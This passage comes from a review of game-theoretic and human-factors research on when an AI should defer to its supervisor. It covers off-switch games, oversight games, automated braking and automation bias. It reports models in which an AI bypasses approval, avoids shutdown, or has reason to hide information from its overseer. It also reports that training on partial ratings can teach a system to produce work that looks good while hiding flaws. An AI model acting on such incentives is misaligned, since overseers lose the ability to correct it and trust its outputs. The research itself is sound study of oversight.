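A real supervisor sometimes makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability *ε*, waiting yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *ε*) − 0.4 × 10 × *ε*, or 6 − 10*ε*, which is better than acting only if *ε* is below 0.4. When good and bad actions have equal stakes and the action is more likely good than bad, the robot should wait if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95 per cent confident its action is good should therefore wait only for a supervisor who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool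 in a self-driving car, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

These models assume, rather optimistically, that the supervisor errs mostly on unimportant decisions. The probability that she allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a higher *β* means more erratic choices. With *β* = 5, she chooses wrongly about 12 per cent of the time when 10 is at stake and 45 per cent of the time when 1 is at stake. But a supervisor who can't see a cracked pipe may well make her worst errors on the most important decisions.

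*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) models the robot's uncertainty as a move by Nature, which draws the action's value from a probability distribution that both players know. An actual AI system would have only an estimate of that distribution. Suppose it estimates a 99 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 rather than −10, when the true chance is 60 per cent, and the supervisor errs 5 per cent of the time. The system calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for waiting, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for waiting. The robot's uncertainty therefore protects the supervisor only if the robot is roughly as uncertain as it should be.

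### Obedience to a supervisor who makes mistakes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model how a robot would learn its supervisor's preferences. In each round, the supervisor gives an order and the robot can follow it or do something else. She knows her preferences but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the robot can learn what she prefers only from her orders.

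A robot that always obeys does exactly as well as its supervisor's orders. If it has a correct model of how she chooses, it can instead infer her preferences from the whole history of orders and take the action that suits them best. On average this never does worse than obedience, and it does better unless she always gives the best order. Suppose a supervisor orders the best valve setting seven times in ten, and the other orders each cost the company 5. Obedience then costs an average of 1.5 per order. A robot that eventually learned her preferences would avoid this loss entirely, but it would then follow only the seven good orders in ten. If the supervisor is more erratic, the robot eventually gains more but takes longer to learn her preferences, because her orders are poorer evidence of them.

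A robot with a wrong model of its supervisor's preferences can do worse than one that simply follows orders. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot choosing among ten actions whose value depended on ten features. When they left some features out of the robot's model, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, it became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

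Suppose the pumping station's controller models its supervisor's preferences about pressure, flow and energy use, but not about people. The supervisor orders the valve shut because a repair crew is in the chamber. No combination of preferences about pressure, flow and energy use would explain that order, so the controller treats it as a mistake and opens the valve.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features in a robot's model of human preferences. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to follow the order. If too many orders fail the check, the model is probably missing something, and the robot continues to obey. The test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. But it can only detect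 a missing feature that affected the early orders. A controller whose model leaves out crews in the valve chamber will still pass if no crew enters during the trial period.

The test relies on maximum likelihood, a simple method that estimates preferences by picking those that make the orders most probable. Under the paper's assumptions, this method leads to the same actions even if the robot misjudges how often the supervisor errs, whereas the theoretically optimal method does not. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

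### When each side sees part of the situation

Both models so far give the supervisor everything she needs to judge an action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. Their game runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a state of the world. The supervisor and the AI each receive an observation that depends on the state, and neither sees the other's.
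2. The AI acts, waits or switches itself off.
3. If it waits, the supervisor allows the action or switches the AI off.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

Garber and colleagues then look for the pair of policies, one for each side, with the highest expected payoff.

In the File Deletion Game, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has code that works only with the older version ("legacy") or only with the newer one ("modern"). Only the user knows the version, and only the assistant knows the code type. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code, and not running it yields zero.

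| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 refuses because the average payoff is −1, and a user with version 2.0 agrees because the average payoff is +2. The overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most the two can achieve without talking to each other. The user follows the same rule as before, and the outcome changes only for legacy code on version 1.0. She used to refuse that code because she couldn't tell it from the modern code that would have crashed her computer. The assistant can tell them apart, so it bypasses her in half of all cases, even though it shares her aims and she is perfectly rational.

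The assistant shouldn't decide everything either. If it never asked, the best it could achieve is 1/2.

Garber and colleagues prove that one side can decide alone without loss if the other side's observation adds nothing to what the first already knows about the state. The deciding side doesn't need to know the full state, only everything relevant that the other side knows. An AI can therefore always wait if its supervisor knows everything it knows, as in the original Off-Switch Game, where the supervisor knows more. If the AI knows everything she knows, it never needs to wait. At the pumping station, neither side meets this condition, because each has information the other lacks.

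Communication can create the same condition. If the AI can pass on its whole observation, the supervisor can have sole authority, and the reverse also holds. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant would only need to report one word, "legacy" or "modern", and then wait. If the report were true, the user could approve exactly the two good combinations, for a payoff of 2. She would keep the final say and do better than under the arrangement with a payoff of 7/4.

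### Why better information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that an AI doesn't always wait more often as its supervisor learns more, even though it can always wait for a supervisor who knows everything it knows. In a second version of the game, the operating system can be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code can be type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| User's version | Type A | Type B |
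|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the user can see only whether her version begins with 1 or 2. She refuses if it begins with 1 and agrees if it begins with 2. The assistant does best by always waiting, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

Now she can see the full version number. With version 1.1, agreeing makes sense because she gains 3 if the code is type B. But she can't see the code type, so she would also agree to type A and lose 2. With version 1.0, she would refuse type A code even though running it would gain her 1. The assistant therefore stops asking about type A and runs it, because it is worth running on average, and waits only with type B. The payoff rises to 4/3.

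If the assistant had kept waiting every time, the user's better information would still have raised the payoff from 1 to 7/6. The remaining gain of 1/6 comes from bypassing her. A user who valued the right to decide could keep it by giving up that gain, which would be a reasonable trade in many settings.

Giving the AI less information can also make it wait less. In another example, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a program. The user knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees whether the program has few, some or many bugs.

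| User | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can distinguish all three levels fixes the bugs immediately when there are many, which suits both kinds of user, and otherwise waits. When it waits, novices agree to the fix and experts refuse, so no harmful fix goes ahead. An assistant that can't distinguish "some" from "many" has to treat them alike. If it waited in both cases, an expert would refuse the +2 fix along with the −1 fix, so it fixes the bugs in both and waits only when there are few. It then waits in a third of cases instead of two-thirds, and the payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

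Letting the AI communicate can also make it wait less often if the communication is limited. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI sees one of three things. If it can't send messages, its best policy is always to wait. If it can send one of two messages, the best policy is to wait in only two of the three situations, and those two can be made as rare as one likes. With three possible messages, it can report everything it sees, and always waiting is optimal again. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like these arise outside constructed examples.

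### What the game assumes

Garber and colleagues list four simplifications:

- The supervisor and the AI have the same payoff.
- Human feedback is free. In the +10 or −10 example, a cost of more than 4 per question would make the robot act without asking. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results of the Off-Switch Game need this assumption.
- There is only one step, so nobody learns from the result or has to live with later consequences.
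- The supervisor is rational.

Both sides also know the rules of the game, including how likely each state is and what it is worth. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff may not capture everything the supervisor cares about. In that case, an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise the payoff may be doing something she would object to.

They also relax the assumption that the supervisor is rational by considering one who ignores the fact that the AI chose to ask and relies only on her own observation. More information can make such a supervisor worse off. Suppose one detail on her screen is a bad sign on average but harmless whenever the AI asks. If she sees it, she refuses an action she should have allowed, whereas she would agree if her display merged it with better signs. An AI that shares her aims could therefore have a reason to show her less information.

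### Evaluators who see only part of the result

Garber and colleagues report a related result from Emmons and colleagues (2024), who showed that an AI may have an incentive to interfere with a person's observations even in an *assistance game*, a model in which the AI's only goal is to maximise that person's payoff. Because this setting is idealised, the incentive can't be dismissed as a defect of one training method.

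In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a system's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. According to Garber and colleagues, Lang and colleagues (2024) found that when the raters see only part of the situation, the system can learn to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

Suppose the office rates each hour of the pumping station's operation by its two gauges. Isolating the leak would lower the pressure for an hour and earn a poor rating. Running the pumps faster would keep both gauges normal while more water escaped. Training on those ratings would favour running the pumps faster, even though everybody rated honestly. Because the system's objective comes from what the office can see, the system and the office never have the shared payoff that the games assume.

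### The Oversight Game

An agent working through a long task must repeatedly choose between acting and asking. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this with a trained agent that proposes an action at each step. A control layer around the agent either *plays*, which carries out the action, or *asks*. The supervisor simultaneously chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. She can correct the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and she oversees, so she can't stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings in which forced intervention is too expensive or impossible.

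The paper's main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one situation and changes nothing else. If the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the supervisor worse off either, provided two conditions hold. First, the game must be a *Markov potential game*, which means that whenever one player alone changes policy, a shared quantity called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's expected payoff. Second, the part of the supervisor's payoff that lies outside the potential must not fall when the agent asks less, so she can't have a separate interest in receiving questions. In the proof, the agent's gain equals the gain in the potential, and the supervisor receives that same gain plus a non-negative change in the rest of her payoff.

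The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. The theorem is then nearly true by definition, since whatever helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards, in which the only correction is a shutdown and each question reduces the supervisor's reward. That version assumes that the proposed action is worth at least as much to her as to the agent. The economists' biased subordinate gains something extra whenever she approves, so the assumption could easily fail in that case.

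They also bound the supervisor's loss when aims differ slightly. If each player's reward contains a private part of at most *κ* per step, and both discount each later step by a factor *γ*, the supervisor can lose at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*) from a switch that benefits the agent. This guarantee is weak over long tasks. With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, the limit is 40. In Overman and Bayati's first experiment, the penalty is 50 for a safety violation and 0.1 for a question, so a private interest no larger than the penalty for one question could, in the worst case, allow a loss almost as large as the penalty for a violation.

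That experiment used a 10-by-12 grid. After the agent had learned an efficient route to a goal, the researchers put lava across the route in three places. The simulated supervisor could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so its corrections were random safe steps. The agent and the supervisor learned when to ask and when to oversee from a shared reward that penalised violations, questions and oversight. The violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 training rounds. By the end, both were intervening at 28.2 per cent of steps, down from about half.

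The second experiment used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an AI assistant works with simulated tools such as email and payment services. Some requests omit important details. For example, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without specifying the amount or whether to buy or sell. One language model of about 30 billion parameters learned the agent's part and another learned the supervisor's. The agent asked 99.4 per cent of the time at risky points and 3.9 per cent at safe points. The supervisor oversaw 99.8 per cent of the time at risky points and 2.7 per cent at safe points.

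These results show that two models can learn to coordinate when a shared reward penalises dangerous steps. No people took part, and the risky steps in each scenario were already labelled with the probability and severity of harm. A supervisor couldn't supply those labels for dangers that only the agent can see.

### A question as a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends the Oversight Game to the case where the system and its supervisor each have information the other lacks. In its example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the operator on the floor can't see, but the robot can't observe how she weighs speed against safety. She values the grab at +430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. She puts the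 chance of a broken bracket at 30 per cent, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and is content to let the robot proceed.

Suppose the robot has detected that the bracket is broken, and asking the operator lowers their shared payoff by 100. If she treats questions as routine, she still expects +49 and says yes, so asking would lower the payoff without changing the outcome. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the shelf falls, even though the two have the same payoff and together had all the information needed to prevent it.

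The failure disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. The operator then takes the question as a warning and stops the grab. The robot puts the chance that she minds about toppled shelves at only one half, but the rule still gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average compared with never asking.

This is an argument against asking for approval before every action, as a system at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale does. If the robot asks every time, the supervisor learns nothing about the bracket from the question. Tong suggests making questions credible, or rare enough to be informative.

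An operator who ignores the warnings could still learn from experience. In this example, nine in ten grabs from a broken bracket end in an accident that never happens with a sound one. She would soon find out that the bracket is broken, but each attempt would carry an expected loss of 840. Tong also shows that a question she ignores today can be worth asking if she takes it into account from the next round on. How best to combine experience and questions over many rounds remains an open problem.

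### Information without shared aims

Of the results from these models, Garber and colleagues' result on sole authority comes closest to showing that whoever knows more should decide, but it depends entirely on the supervisor and the system having the same payoff.

In a variant of the earlier example, the AI knows whether the action is worth +10 or −10, while the supervisor knows only the odds. If she decides, she allows the action and expects a payoff of 2. If she gives the final say to an AI with the same aims, she expects 6. An AI with the opposite aims would act only when the action was harmful, so she would expect −4. If the probability of opposite aims is *m*, her expected payoff from delegating is 6 − 10*m*, which is better than deciding herself only when *m* is below 0.4. If an AI with opposite aims could also find an action worth −1,000 to her, that limit would fall to about 0.004.

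The formula is the same as the one for a supervisor who errs with probability *ε*, but *m* is much harder to estimate. A supervisor's error rate can be estimated from records of past decisions, at least when somebody later learns the right answer. But an AI with different aims may make the same choices as a well-aligned one in every recorded case and differ only in a new one. A supervisor who lacks the AI's information may also be unable to tell good choices from bad ones, even afterwards.

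An assistant's willingness to ask is also a poor guide to whether it shares the user's aims. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant that shares her aims runs legacy code without asking, and in a quarter of all cases the program fails and she loses 1 without having approved it. If the assistant's aims were the opposite of hers and she kept to the same rule, it would do best with legacy code by asking permission. She would refuse to run the code on version 1.0, where it would have helped her, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails.

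Having the assistant report the code type wouldn't help the user either, since a hostile assistant could misreport it. She would need her own tool to read the code. If the assistant couldn't act without her approval, the tool would raise her payoff from 1 to 2. A user who was already certain of the assistant's aims, and let it run legacy code without asking, would gain only 1/4 from the same tool.

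## Models in which authority moves between person and machine

The economic models fix the division of authority in advance. In many vehicles and plants, the division changes during operation because the person is better placed to decide at some moments and the machine at others. Under this trading of authority, the person keeps the final say if only they may order a switch. A machine that may order one can overrule the person, at least for a few seconds, which an influential principle of aviation design forbids.

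### The principle of human final authority

Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center was a leading advocate of the principle that a person must always have final authority over the automation. He set out an approach called human-centred automation in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) and *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996). Billings reasoned that people must be in command of a human-machine system because they are responsible for what it does, and that to command it they need to know what the automation is doing. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) cites similar views from David Woods, a researcher on human-machine systems, and from a training manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

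Another reason is practical. Algorithms can do only what their designers built them to do, so somebody has to be able to take over in unforeseen situations (Tessier and Dehais, 2012, *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*).

Inagaki and Sheridan accept that authority and responsibility belong together, but point out that a person may have full authority and no time to use it. If a driver has only a fraction of a second to react, it makes little sense to hold the driver responsible just because the design reserved every decision for a person. They argue that a machine should sometimes take authority on its own initiative, and they use probability theory to work out when.

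### Warning, blocking and acting

Inagaki and Sheridan consider two kinds of mistake by a driver: failing to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply, and starting to do something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The car's computer could warn the driver or intervene itself. The model allows the computer to make mistakes too. If it were never wrong, intervening would clearly be better, since people ignore some warnings and need time to react to the rest.

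In the braking case, the traffic is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either braking (A, for action) or not (NA). Quotation marks show the computer's classification, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe. The computer checks the traffic first, and it checks the driver only if the traffic seems unsafe. It steps in when the results are "U" and "NA".

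Suppose the situation really is unsafe and the driver isn't braking. If the two checks fail independently of each other, the probability that a warning prevents an accident is

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning),

where IA means that the driver initiates the necessary action. For automatic braking, the last factor disappears, so it prevents at least as many of these accidents as a warning does. But either system can also be triggered when the traffic is safe, with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). A false warning is annoying and may make the driver distrust the system. False braking may cause a collision from behind.

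Inagaki and Sheridan give formulas but no numbers, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose the computer recognises 95 per cent of unsafe situations and 99 per cent of cases in which the driver isn't braking, and drivers respond in time to 70 per cent of warnings. Warnings would then prevent 66 per cent of the accidents (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70), and automatic braking would prevent 94 per cent (0.95 × 0.99).

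Which design is safer overall also depends on how rare emergencies are. Take a million moments when the driver isn't braking, of which ten are unsafe, and suppose the computer misclassifies one safe moment in a thousand. Automatic braking prevents about 9.4 accidents and warnings prevent 6.6, a difference of 2.8. But automatic braking also turns about 990 false warnings into false brakings. It is therefore safer only if fewer than about one false braking in 350 causes an accident as serious as the ones it prevents.

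More generally, let *p* be the proportion of these moments that are unsafe, *d* the probability that the computer detects the emergency, *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning, and *f* the probability of a false intervention in a safe moment. Let *L* be the harm from an accident and *h* the extra harm from a false intervention compared with a false warning. Automatic action is safer if

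*pd*(1 − *r*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*fh*.

The case for letting the machine take control on its own initiative is strongest when drivers have little chance of responding to a warning and a mistaken intervention does little harm.

If the computer waited longer before intervening, it would have more information and raise fewer false alarms, but the driver would have less time to respond. If the proportion of drivers who responded in time fell to 40 per cent, warnings would prevent only 38 per cent of the accidents. Automatic braking would prevent 94 per cent, provided the car could still stop. The best time for the computer to act may therefore be after it is too late for a warning to be useful.

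### Blocking a lane change

For the lane change, the computer works in the opposite order. It first infers that the driver intends to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear. It can respond with a warning, with *soft protection*, which stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver push through, or with *hard protection*, which ignores the driver's steering for a while.

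The numbers in the table are again illustrative. The computer detects 90 per cent of intended lane changes and 95 per cent of approaching cars, so it detects 85.5 per cent of dangerous lane changes. Drivers abandon the lane change in 70 per cent of cases after a warning and in 85 per cent after soft protection.

| Design | Collisions prevented | Effect of a false alarm | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|
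| Warning | 60% | Annoys the driver | Driver |
| Soft protection | 73% | Driver must push harder | Driver |
| Hard protection | 86% | Driver can't make a safe lane change | Computer |

Hard protection again prevents the most collisions, but its mistakes matter more. A driver might be steering round an obstacle that the computer hasn't detected, and hard protection would prevent the driver from acting on that better information. Inagaki and Sheridan also expect false alarms to be difficult to reduce here, because engineers tend to prefer a false alarm to a missed danger and no single threshold suits drivers who differ in skill and perception of risk.

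In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and two colleagues published in 2007 and 2008, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that acts when they have failed to, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, had cautioned that people might not accept automation that can make decisions when time is short. The computer in the simulator experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might be even less willing to accept a real system.

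### The rejected take-off

Inagaki used a similar probability model for an engine failure during take-off. The crew must either stop on the runway or continue and climb on the remaining power. Above a speed called V1, the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway left, so the crew must continue. The decision usually belongs to the pilot, who must make it quickly and often with uncertain information. Pilots sometimes reject a take-off when they should have continued, and some of these aircraft run off the end of the runway.

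Inagaki concluded that authority over the decision should pass between the pilot and the automation according to the situation.

To see why the time available matters, suppose the aircraft gains 4 knots every second. The pilot needs two seconds to understand an engine alarm and start braking, and a computer needs half a second. If the alarm sounds 20 knots below V1, the pilot has five seconds and can use some of them to check whether the other instruments agree with it. If it sounds 4 knots below V1, the pilot would start braking 4 knots above V1, and the computer 2 knots below it. Requiring the pilot to decide therefore effectively rules out a safe stop when the alarm sounds in that last second.

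A false alarm close to V1 could lead the computer to reject a good take-off at high speed, when continuing would have been safe even with one failed engine. Whether the computer should have authority to stop the aircraft at that point depends on how often the alarm is wrong and how dangerous stopping is compared with continuing.

### When person and machine follow different plans

Passing authority back and forth creates a new problem if one side doesn't notice the transfer. The aerospace researchers Tessier and Dehais describe authority as control over a particular resource, such as a robot's steering, and distinguish three strengths of authority. *Access* lets an agent use the resource when it is free, *pre-emptability* lets it take the resource from the other agent, and a *control guarantee* lets it keep the resource once it has it.

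If both sides have only access, each has to wait for the other to finish, whereas if both have pre-emptability, they can take control from each other indefinitely. Tessier and Dehais define a conflict as one agent's goal preventing another from achieving its own, which can happen even when neither is malfunctioning. They criticise one earlier scheme because it detects disagreements between a person and a machine but does not specify who should prevail.

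They demonstrated such a conflict in an experiment with a ground robot and a remote operator. When the robot found a target, the operator took manual control to identify it. The experimenters then triggered a battery failure, which made the robot start returning to base by itself. On the operator's screen, the battery icon changed colour, the control mode flashed from "manual" to "supervised", and a message announced the return to base.

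Nine of the 13 participants didn't understand what the robot was doing. Eye-tracking showed that they had not looked at the relevant parts of the screen. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot kept trying to go home. Tessier and Dehais call this *attentional tunnelling*, an excessive focus on one task or display that makes people miss important information elsewhere. They report that in earlier flight-simulator studies, pilots in conflict with an automated system also devoted almost all their attention to resolving the conflict and missed visual and auditory alarms.

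In the braking model, *r*, the chance of a response to a warning, may therefore be lowest just when person and machine disagree. Another alarm may not help much if the person isn't taking in the existing ones. In a second experiment, with 11 participants, the researchers instead replaced the operator's camera view for four seconds with a message about the battery failure. Nine participants immediately let the robot return to base. The other two said they had understood the conflict but thought they had enough time to finish.

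Those two participants used their final say with the relevant information in front of them, whereas most people in the first experiment kept control because they didn't know there was a decision to make. The message therefore made human authority more meaningful, even though the machine briefly took away the view the operator wanted. But both experiments were small, and the machine was right about the battery. If the message were false, the same technique could hide information the operator needs.

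### Authority that depends on an AI system's record

Two proposals from 2026 would adjust an AI system's authority according to evidence about its performance. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a weight *α* between 0 and 1. An organisation has one recommendation from an AI and another from an independently validated reference method, and it carries out

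*α* × (AI recommendation) + (1 − *α*) × (reference recommendation).

For example, if the AI recommends putting 80 per cent of a fund into shares, the reference method recommends 40 per cent and *α* is 0.25, the fund puts 50 per cent into shares. Blending works for amounts of money, but not for choices such as whether to reject a take-off.

At each step, Dixon's policy chooses the *α* that maximizes expected return minus penalties plus the discounted value of later steps. The penalties are for operational risk, distance from the reference recommendation, the cost of intervening, and *α* times Belief-at-Risk. Belief-at-Risk is *H*(1 + *D*)*C*, where *H* measures uncertainty about the current conditions, *D* measures how much beliefs about them have just changed, and *C* is the expected loss.

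Suppose a market is either calm, with no loss, or in crisis, with a loss of 1. If the estimated chance of a crisis is steady at 10 per cent, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.05. If that estimate jumps from 10 to 50 per cent, Belief-at-Risk rises to about 0.76, which pushes *α* down. But if a crisis is certain, *H* is zero and so is Belief-at-Risk. This penalty therefore disappears when the expected loss is highest, leaving only the policy's other penalties.

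Dixon found that changing only the AI's reported confidence left its authority unchanged. This is reassuring, but it follows from the design, because the formula doesn't use reported confidence. But the AI supplies probabilities that the policy uses in its belief update, so an overconfident system could still gain authority by making *H* too small.

Dixon tested the policy in simulations and by replaying historical market data with stored AI outputs, which he altered to represent better and worse systems, but did not test it in live use. In the replay, the policy gave an unreliable AI an average weight of 0.17 and a reliable one 0.54. With the unreliable AI, the policy had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 0.99, compared with 0.83 for following the AI alone. With the reliable AI, its ratio was 0.39, compared with 1.56 for following the AI alone. The policy gave the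 better system more authority, as intended, but lost much of the benefit of using it. Dixon presents the policy as a way to govern delegation rather than to maximise returns. In simulations, it beat five simpler rules on a "governance utility" score in three of four conditions, but that score penalises delegation under risk, much as the policy's own objective does.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a principle of minimum sufficient oversight, which means using as little oversight as will meet a quality target. For each type of task, let *σ* be the AI's success rate before anyone corrects its work, and let *α* be the share of the work it handles under oversight. The rule minimises the total of *α*²/√(*σ*(1 − *σ*)) over all tasks, while keeping the average of *ασ* at or above the target. The solution for each task is

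*α* = (*λ*/2) × *σ*√(*σ*(1 − *σ*)),

up to a cap that may rise with *σ*. The number *λ* is the same for all tasks and is just large enough to meet the target.

This formula delegates the most work to the AI on tasks where it succeeds about 75 per cent of the time. Where the cap doesn't apply, the formula delegates less than a third as much on tasks with a 99 per cent success rate. Azevedo attributes this to reviewers rarely finding errors in work the AI already does well. That is a good reason to review such work less, but it doesn't obviously justify delegating less of it. The cap is a more natural guide to how much authority the AI should have.

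The most useful part of the proposal is its distinction between the AI's own success rate and the success rate after correction. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of its errors, 90 per cent of the final results are correct. If an organisation used the 90 per cent figure to justify removing the reviewer, the share of correct results would fall to two-thirds. Azevedo calls this *masking* and recommends basing authority on the uncorrected rate.

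The proposal also gives a test for whether delegation is feasible. Suppose the target is 80 per cent accuracy, the AI alone is right 55 per cent of the time, and reviewers catch 65 per cent of the errors in the work they check. The reviewers must check at least 85 per cent of the work to meet the target. If they don't have time for that, the organisation needs a better AI, better reviewers or an easier task.

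Azevedo tested these results mainly in simulations built on the same assumptions as the theory, including a fixed rate of catching errors and an AI that doesn't adapt to its reviewers. He also applied them to a reconstructed software-development process with 2,400 items, but says the work is not a production study.

### Error probabilities for rare situations

All these models need probabilities that are hardest to estimate where the decision matters most. In the braking example, a tester would soon learn from ordinary driving how often the computer brakes for no reason, but would see few real emergencies. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the computer misses fewer than 5 per cent of emergencies, the tester would need at least 59 emergencies without a miss. At ten emergencies per million moments, that means observing about 5.9 million moments. Showing with the same confidence that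 it misses fewer than one in a thousand would take about 300 million moments. Staged tests are much quicker, but they cover only the kinds of emergency that testers anticipate.

Azevedo's method also discounts evidence as it ages, which makes the AI's success rate on rare tasks even harder to estimate. His estimate settles at an average of the true rate, weighted by how fast new observations arrive, and a starting assumption, weighted by how fast old observations lose relevance. Suppose the true rate is 80 per cent, the starting assumption is 50 per cent and old evidence loses relevance at a rate of 2. The estimate settles at 75 per cent if observations arrive at a rate of 10, but at about 51 per cent if they arrive at a rate of 0.1. In the second case, the AI's authority on the task would depend almost entirely on the starting assumption.

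## Experiments with people who have the final say over an automated adviser

The braking model depends on the probability that a driver responds to a warning, and the off-switch games depend on the probability that a supervisor approves a bad action. Psychologists have measured similar probabilities by giving people the final say over an automated adviser and making the adviser fail at known moments. Because the experimenters know the right answer every time, they can distinguish sensible deference from automation bias, which was not possible with the pumping station's log.

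### When the aid is silent and when it is wrong

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes on a personal computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. The flights contained 100 map and gauge events in all.

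Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce an event six times and made a recommendation that contradicted the gauges or the map another six times. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who checked them could have avoided every error.

Missing an event that the aid did not announce is an *error of omission*, and following a wrong recommendation is an *error of commission*. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of the six, and almost a quarter followed them all.

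The table shows the average number of correct responses. The last figure for wrong recommendations follows from the others by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong recommendation | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. Skitka and colleagues state in their abstract that people without an aid outperformed those who had one, but that was true only when the aid failed. The aid gave students about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about 6 fewer when it failed. It was worth having as long as a mistake during one of its failures did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. At a pumping station whose aid catches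 routine changes in pressure but misses cracked pipes, that ratio could easily be much higher.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. But those who said that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This fits the prediction by Athey and colleagues that people do less when a machine may find the answer for them, although students with the aid reported working just as hard as those without it. They also followed the moving target with the joystick no better, so there is no sign that they used the aid to free their attention for that task.

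Professional pilots can make the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. Supervisors may therefore not check a system in the way they say they would.

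### Attempts to make people check

In a second experiment, Skitka tried telling people to check the aid, the obvious remedy when they know it can fail and have perfect gauges to check it against. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's recommendations and another that they must, and taught a third about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every recommendation.

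On average, the students followed 3.25 of six wrong recommendations and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Neither the on-screen prompt nor the order to verify made a difference. Teaching people about the two errors reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no effect on missed events. A likely reason is that people have no occasion to check when the system announces nothing.

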